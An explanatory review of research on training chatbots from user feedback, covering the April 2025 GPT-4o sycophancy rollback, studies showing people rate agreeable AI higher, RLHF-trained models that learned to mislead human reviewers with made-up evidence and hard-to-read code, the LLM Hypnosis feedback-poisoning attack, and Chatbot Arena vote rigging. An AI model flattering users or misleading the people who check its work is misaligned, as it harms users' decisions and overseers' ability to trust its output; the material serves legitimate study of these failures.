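*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large public collections of chats. WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M came mostly from people trying out chatbots. In a hand-checked sample, feedback was far more common than it had been through BlenderBot 3's buttons, and most of it was negative. It appeared in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat users and 43 of 74 from LMSYS users.

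Finding this feedback automatically was much harder. With the team's best prompt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback when checking whole conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

Praise was especially risky to learn from. Some users thanked the chatbot for complying with a harmful request, and in both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. A model that learned to repeat praised replies could therefore learn to break its safety rules. Praise for pleasing replies can also teach a model to flatter users, a problem that contributed to OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

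Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method simply encouraged praised replies and discouraged criticized ones. The others had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write new replies for the small models to imitate. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

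| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

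Most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model, which needed no feedback. Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench but lowered scores on WildBench, where Vicuna did worse than with no training. Results with the LMSYS data were similar, except that using the complaints did not raise Mistral's MT-Bench score.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users state clearly what they want in WildBench requests. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This explanation seems plausible, because a complaint often adds a requirement missing from the original request.

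### Was the feedback bad, or the test?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that automatic judges miss the benefit. They had developed the method for finding feedback that Liu and colleagues built on, so they were partly defending their own approach.

They first removed feedback that applied to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may not want a vegan recipe. A model classified only 48% of the complaints as applying to everyone who made the same request.

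They then asked models to improve faulty replies, with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 26% without feedback and 53% with it. These figures are rough because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these conversations.

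In a more reliable test, the researchers planted errors in the replies, for example by removing a condition from a database command so that it deleted every user's account. Here the checks agreed well with human judgment. Gemini fixed 96% of the errors with feedback that explained the solution and 86% without it, while Qwen fixed 78% with it and 43% without it. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong raised Gemini's success rate by about 3 percentage points and Qwen's by about 10.

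Don-Yehiya and colleagues next selected cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better reply. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the fixed one in only 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real errors. It often preferred replies with better style that still contained the error. Judges did worse on errors that a similar model could not fix without help, probably because a model that cannot find an error is unlikely to recognize its correction.

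This could explain part of the poor WildBench result, because an automatic judge scored that test too. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same judge scored MT-Bench, where models trained on complaints mostly did better. To account for the whole result, the blind spot would have to be much larger on long and difficult requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested only whether feedback helps a model revise a reply. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this.

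## ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said that a training signal based on thumbs ratings was one likely cause.

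Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Tay went wrong partly because some users set out to sabotage it, but OpenAI reported no attack on ChatGPT. As far as anyone knows, the ratings came from people who honestly marked the replies they liked.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. The shorter one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, according to a post on the company's community forum. The longer one, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gives these dates:

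- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update to users.
- **27 April (Sunday):** After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- **28 April (Monday):** OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

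OpenAI wrote that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the company admitted it had not paid enough attention to how many of them wanted deeply personal advice.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI combines several reward signals during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write higher-scoring replies. These signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets.

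The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse too, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

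In its first account, OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second account attributes the problem to more changes and presents the diagnosis as an early assessment. The accounts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs data was, because the first describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training and the second describes an additional reward introduced with this update.

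### How a second reward can change the winner

Adding a new reward can reverse a model's preferences even if the old reward stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The main reward gives 0.8 to a candid reply that explains the risks and 0.6 to a flattering reply that praises the user's courage. A reward trained on thumbs ratings gives the candid reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9.

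If w is the weight on the thumbs reward, the combined score is:

combined score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

| Weight on thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.63 | Candid |
| 25% | 0.675 | 0.675 | Tie |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The candid reply scores 0.2 higher on the main reward, but the flattering one scores 0.6 higher on the thumbs reward. Because the second gap is three times as large, the flattering reply wins overall once the thumbs reward has more than a quarter of the total weight. A developer who looks only at the weights could easily think that the main reward still determines the result.

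OpenAI also wrote that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, which can happen even when the combination is bad. Suppose the candid reply starts 0.2 ahead of the flattering one, and three changes each reduce its lead by 0.08. With any one change the candid reply still wins by 0.12, but with all three it loses by 0.04, so a team that tested the changes one at a time would never see the flattering reply win.

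These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before release, the update's results generally looked good on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests that could have held up the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

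OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but nobody formally flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

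The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this problem because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. In the restaurant example, users in a trial would rate the flattering reply higher, and the developer would count that as an improvement. Such a trial can find replies that annoy people, but to find replies that please and mislead them, a developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

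### What outsiders could check

Users could see the flattery, and many complained. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a post on his software blog, Willison called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and said several journalists had contacted him about the story. He was much happier with the longer account, which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's explanation of the cause. The company did not publish the reward weights, the A/B test results or the training data. It also did not report a comparison between the update and an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test. The explanation is plausible, and somewhat more credible because it is not very flattering to the company.

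Some retellings also changed details. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI had instructed its testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, without saying whether anyone had told them to focus on these.

OpenAI promised a number of changes after the incident:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
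- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in how it uses feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to let expert judgment block a release most directly addresses what went wrong in April. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but it may not solve the problem, because people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

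### People rate agreement highly

OpenAI's explanation depends on users giving better ratings to replies that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this with 1,604 people.

The researchers first found that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, but the models cleared the writer 51% of the time on average.

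The GPT-4o version in this comparison dated from November 2024, about five months before the faulty update. It had cleared the writers of all four posts that the researchers later used in their first experiment. Going back to an earlier version may therefore have removed the worst of the flattery but not the underlying tendency.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of those four posts. Each person read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the writer's side, or a rewritten reply in a similar style that sided with the Reddit voters. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to treat the person's actions as justified or to treat them as unjustified.

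The table gives the average difference between people who got the agreeing chatbot and people who got the disagreeing one.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
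| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants were about as likely to call the agreeing chatbot objective or fair as the disagreeing one. Many seem to have mistaken flattery for an honest opinion. This is a serious problem for any filter that relies on ratings, because asking these people whether a reply was biased, or asking them to rate more honestly, would not help.

The second experiment made a rather extreme comparison, though. The researchers had told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the person's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which most people would dislike even if they valued honest advice. The participants had also described fairly ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows how many of them were in the wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer support to condemnation, but weaker evidence that they prefer flattery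 to tactful criticism.

### A respectful assistant that disagrees

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made a fairer comparison. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and to remain respectful. Of the two sycophantic versions, one was mildly agreeable and the other strongly agreeable. The default version received no personality instructions.

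The researchers first ran these versions through standard tests. In one, a user stated an opinion about language research before asking for the model's view. In another, a user repeatedly pushed the model towards a wrong answer to a factual question.

| Version | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
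| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Another 198 each used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Although the objective version had done best under pressure, participants rated it significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the default version.

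So people gave disagreement lower ratings even when the model had instructions to be respectful. But neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users most of the time. With only about 50 people per version in each experiment, the researchers could easily have missed a small difference. Extra flattery may also stop raising ratings after a certain point.

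The experiments also found less harm than one might expect. The four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. People who had talked to the objective version were more likely than those who had used the default to become less confident in their opinions. Lower confidence could be a benefit on a contested question, but most people would not reward it with a thumbs-up.

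Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. Users may well mean this, but someone rating a single reply usually has no independent way to check it, so the rating mostly reflects how the conversation felt.

### Wrong answers that look right

In Cheng's experiments people were judging their own behavior, and it is easy to see why they might be biased. Reviewers with no personal stake can also approve the wrong answer when a model has learned to make it convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgments of models before and after preference training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

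In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests.

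The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from general votes on Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. For programming, they had no large set of human judgments, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They had found that their reviewers also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

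Training barely improved the share of correct answers, but reviewers approved more answers. "Wrong answers accepted" is the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
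| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, reviewers ended up wrong more often than right, so a majority vote among independent reviewers would do worse than a single reviewer.

The trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. The question-answering model's answers included made-up evidence that reviewers found more convincing, and they contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the reviewer had written but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet the reviewer could see its error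 much more easily.

Reviewers used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on its programs after training than before, so they had not become careless.

Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize correctness directly. These models did get better at the tasks and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

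Giving the people who supply the training judgments more time may not be enough to fix the problem. The people who supplied the judgments for the second row had no time limit, yet reviewers' error rate rose most in that row. But the reviewers who tested the finished models had strict time limits, and they might have done much better with an hour for each answer.

This experiment used models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters, which far more capable models have since replaced. The effect may be much larger or smaller today, especially in math and programming, where automatic checks can replace many human judgments.

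### Do ratings cause sycophancy?

Research since 2024 has complicated the idea that human ratings make models sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. They could do this because the developers had released a copy of each model from every stage, which companies such as OpenAI do not normally do.

The researchers used three tests. In the first, they challenged the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted how often it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In the second, they measured how often the model adopted a user's stated opinion. In the third, they checked the model's personal advice for flattery and excessive caution. Higher scores in the table mean more sycophancy. Before preference training, each model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model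 to imitate example replies.

| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Challenged answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Challenged answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
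| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. For personal advice, the big increase came when the models learned to imitate example replies. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by almost 12 points after preference training, during a final stage that rewards answers a machine can verify.

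Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern inside each model that was associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly different training data activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly were collections of example replies. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the examples caused sycophancy, but they argue that developers' choices may deserve more of the blame than users' preferences, because developers choose the examples.

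These results do not rule out the thumbs reward as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The three models have between three and eight billion parameters, and their developers trained them on fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies, whereas OpenAI added a reward based on ratings from its own users to a model that already had several rewards. OpenAI's explanation also requires only that the ratings strengthened an existing tendency toward sycophancy that the main reward had been restraining.

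Other evidence does suggest that preference training can strengthen sycophancy. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), earlier studies found that some forms of sycophancy increased after preference training, but it often remained unclear whether the cause was the learned reward, the method of optimizing it or their interaction. The most reasonable conclusion for now is that ratings are one of several causes, and that their effect varies considerably across models and kinds of sycophancy. A developer who deleted all the thumbs data would probably still have a somewhat sycophantic model.

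Measurements of sycophancy also depend on the wording of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which a model's score changed substantially when the user's view was phrased as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites a warning that many tests rely on automatic judges that nobody has checked against people's own sense of what counts as sycophantic. If one model scores 70% on one test and another model scores 50% on a different test, the scores are therefore weak evidence of which model flatters its users more. Comparisons within one test, such as between training stages, are more reliable.

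### When one user rates dishonestly

Dishonest ratings are also a risk. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user could teach a model false claims by sending messages and rating replies, which every chatbot user can do. The user needed no access to the company's systems or training data.

This was surprising because many researchers had thought preference training mainly changed a model's tone and style. The damage also seemed limited because users can rate only what the model has written, and each person's votes are normally a tiny part of the total.

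Hilel and colleagues simulated the process with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. They mixed an attacker's ratings with ordinary feedback, trained the model on the mixture and then tested it with multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the attacker supplied 10% of 2,000 training examples and promoted claims about things that do not exist, including an animal. Before training, the model favored the false answer to 5% of the questions; afterward, it did so for between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack.

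The researchers also tested the attack with fake financial news. With 1,000 examples from the attacker and 10,000 ordinary ones, the share of false answers rose from 32% to 73%. In another experiment, the attack made the model more likely to write insecure code. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on such a test would probably not notice the attack.

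A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the attack also works with a second training method. This answers one objection to the original study, that it used only one method.

It is unclear whether anyone could do this to a commercial chatbot. The original experiments used one small model and a handful of false claims. They measured which of two answers the model assigned a higher probability, and a model could assign a false answer the higher probability in such a test but rarely produce it in conversation. The attacker also supplied a large share of the feedback, about 9% even in the test with 10,000 ordinary examples. A single account is unlikely to produce that share of the ratings on a service with hundreds of millions of users. Companies may also already filter out such attempts. Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the problem but could not inspect their defenses.

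However, a large number of honest users may protect less well against a particular false claim than it seems, because most of their ratings concern other subjects. An attacker who chose an obscure subject might be the only person rating replies about it.

The simplest safeguard is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter the training data, although a determined attacker could open more accounts. A company could also score users' reliability, as Meta's researchers did in their work on trolls, but those methods compare a person's labels with other people's, so they would be of little use when nobody else had rated the subject. Screening out unusual conversations before training would help with some attacks but would also discard some honest feedback.

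Developers could also limit what a model learns from the ratings, for example by using thumbs for tone and helpfulness but requiring a trusted source before training on a new factual claim. After each round of training, they could ask the model about subjects from the rated conversations and investigate any answers that had changed. This would be more useful than repeating a general knowledge test, because a false claim about one company or one obscure animal can leave the overall score unchanged. OpenAI discovered the GPT-4o problem within a weekend because the new personality affected so many conversations, but a single planted claim might go unnoticed for months.

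## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from public votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. Visitors compare two replies to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego have run the site since April 2023. It began as an academic project and is now called Arena. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings internally, whereas Arena publishes its rankings. AI companies cite these rankings, so developers have a strong reason to want a high place.

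### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, reads two replies side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because a large crowd is unlikely to share one grading standard.

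Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that had mostly met strong opponents. The site first used Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates two players' scores after each game. It later switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind most reward models, to all the votes at once. The scores still use the chess scale. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of two models, the chance that a voter prefers A is:

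P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

With a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance of winning is 1 / 1.56, or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance, and a 10-point lead gives only 51.4%.

Small leads depend on very few votes. If two models met 3,000 times, a 10-point lead would mean about 1,543 wins against 1,457, and the models would be tied if 43 of the leader's votes had gone the other way. Over that many votes, luck alone would put two equally good models more than 12 points apart about one time in 20.

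Chiang and colleagues therefore calculate a range for each score and rank models cautiously. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire range lies above its own. If three models have ranges of 1290–1310, 1300–1320 and 1305–1325, all three rank first.

### How a vote can move a third model

Suppose models X and T have each battled model Y 100 times but never each other. X won 62 times and T won 60. If Y's rating is 1000, X gets 1085 and T gets 1070, so X ranks first.

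Four more people compare X with Y, and all choose Y. X's record falls to 62 wins and 42 losses, which lowers its rating to 1068. T now ranks first, although nobody has cast a new vote on it.

A vote can also raise one model relative to another when neither was part of it. If a fourth model, Z, has been compared only with X, the formula can compare T with Z only through Y and X, so a vote for Y over X raises T relative to Z.

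These indirect comparisons are useful because a new model can get a rating without being matched against every other model. But they also let a dishonest voter help a model by voting on matchups that don't include it.

### What dishonest votes could do

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured the effect of vote rigging using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. They ran every test offline to avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, and they had warned its operators in September 2024. In most tests, they assumed that the attacker could identify which models had written the anonymous replies.

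It was inefficient for an attacker to vote dishonestly only in battles that included the chosen model. The site had more than 190 models and showed two at a time, so any one model appeared in about 1% of battles. The attacker would have to go through roughly 100 battles for each useful vote.

Published estimates of how many votes an attacker needs to alter the leaderboard differ partly because researchers count differently. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* puts the number at roughly a thousand, but counts only battles in which the attacker believes the chosen model took part. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker goes through, and estimate that gaining a single place takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

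In their main test, Min and colleagues found that 20,000 dishonest votes raised models by about ten places on average when the attacker used every battle, compared with four places when the attacker voted only in the model's own battles. The first method therefore took about 2,000 votes per place. They also report that a few hundred such votes could be enough to improve a model's rank, but that must be one of the easier cases.

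The models in these tests also started at around 92nd place, so the ten-place gain is weak evidence of how easily someone could change the rank of a model near the top. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that selective voting could change the order of the best models.

Min and colleagues confirmed that the third-model effect mattered. When they kept the chosen model out of all new battles, voting in battles between other models still raised it by five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place. Anonymity helped more, reducing the gain from about ten places to between four and six when the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles.

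They also tested three defenses:

| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack |
| Flag users whose votes don't follow the usual pattern | Caught some attacks, but an adapted attack reduced detection to 20% and kept most of its gain |
| Discard votes against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time | Reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven |

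The last defense works even if the attacker has many accounts, but it would also discard many honest votes. If one model should beat another 75% of the time, the filter removes the votes of the 25% of people who prefer the weaker one, so the stronger model appears to win every battle. Meta's troll filters had the same weakness.

A site can make votes more expensive to fake without judging the opinions behind them. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote. Its developers worked with the researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* to add CAPTCHA tests and logins. According to that paper, these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Both teams attacked only offline copies, so their results don't show how much manipulation would succeed on the live site.

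### Honest votes for long and polished replies

Honest voters can also reward the wrong things. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters prefer impressive-looking replies to correct ones, and cites a winning reply that misquoted *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Chiang and colleagues, who had an interest in the opposite conclusion, found in 2024 that public votes agreed well with experts' votes.

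Arena tries to correct for length and formatting, which it calls style control. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the Bradley–Terry model can take extra features into account. In a simple version with one feature, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B) + b × d) / 400))

Here d measures how much longer A's reply is, and b is the number of points that extra length is worth to voters. The program estimates b and the ratings together from the votes.

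Suppose A and B meet in 1,000 battles. In 800 of them A's reply is much longer (d = 1), and A wins 500, or 62.5%. In the other 200 the replies are about the same length (d = 0), and each model wins 100. A therefore wins 60% of all battles, which gives it a 70-point lead without the correction. With the correction, the best fit gives A no lead and sets b to 89 points, so A's longer replies account for its whole advantage.

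The correction can go too far, because a longer reply is sometimes better. If people prefer A's long replies because the, extra text explains an important exception, the formula still counts that advantage as an effect of length, and A loses credit it deserved.

A formatting correction also adjusts only for what someone has thought to measure, and flattery and false confidence are harder to count than length. It would not have caught the made-up evidence that Wen and colleagues' model learned to produce from training based on Arena votes. It also doesn't stop dishonest voting. Min and colleagues could still raise models by about four places on a version of the leaderboard corrected for length.

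The effect of style also varies by task. In August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the operators stopped applying style control by default to chatbots that search the web, because style affected votes on them differently.

### Llama 4 in April 2025

Meta showed how much a company could gain by adapting a model to these voters. In early April 2025, its new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says users were puzzled because they did not find it better than some models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one it gave the public.

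In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model. They also published more than 2,000 of its battles and promised to test the public version and update their rules. Surge AI reported that when the customized version was asked what time it was, it gave a list of options with bold text and emojis, but not the time.

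This required no fake votes. The score may well have accurately reflected how much voters liked the customized model, but a developer who chose Maverick because of that score would have received a different model.

### Testing many versions in private

Companies can also enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, look at the scores, and decide which to release. Arena publishes a score only for the released model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. They found ten from Google and none from academic labs.

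A company that picks the best of many scores benefits partly from luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25. The gain therefore depends mainly on how widely the scores vary.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that testing 20 versions would raise the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten. Arena replied that the simulation had simply assumed how much the scores vary. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes.

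Much of this disagreement depends on whether the versions really differ. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5 points in the versions' scores, which is roughly what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, confirms that Arena had simulated identical submissions. A gain of 50 points from 20 tests implies a standard deviation of about 27, which would require voters to like some versions more than others. Since companies have little reason to test 27 copies of the same model, Arena's estimate is probably too low for Meta's tests. But nobody outside these companies knows how much their private scores varied.

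Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena correctly pointed out that the ranges for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. The ranges for the two larger models also overlapped. However, a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise, and the 17-point difference between the identical copies was enough to pass four competitors. The experiment included only one pair of each kind, so it cannot show how large the benefit usually is.

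Collecting new votes after release removes the part of the gain that was luck. Arena considers the rest a good thing, because testing helps companies find their best models. Arena had first responded that its policy stops companies from simply reporting their highest score, since it publishes only the score of the model they release. Willison found this response disappointing because a company can release whichever version scored highest. He argued that the arrangement encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about the versions they dropped.

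Arena also says that any company could submit as many versions of a model as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024, but Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew about it. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of their models unusually rarely.

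### Unequal access to data

Companies whose models take part in battles also receive the prompts people write. Singh and colleagues estimated that 61.4% of the data went to closed models, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. Another 29.7% went to 83 models that anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%, and that the paper's figure of under 9% left out most of them. But the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the totals. They disagree about whether the division was fair. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies happened to have many of those models.

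A company with more of these prompts can prepare for future ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. They then trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The table shows how often each copy beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and what each copy scored on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

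| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

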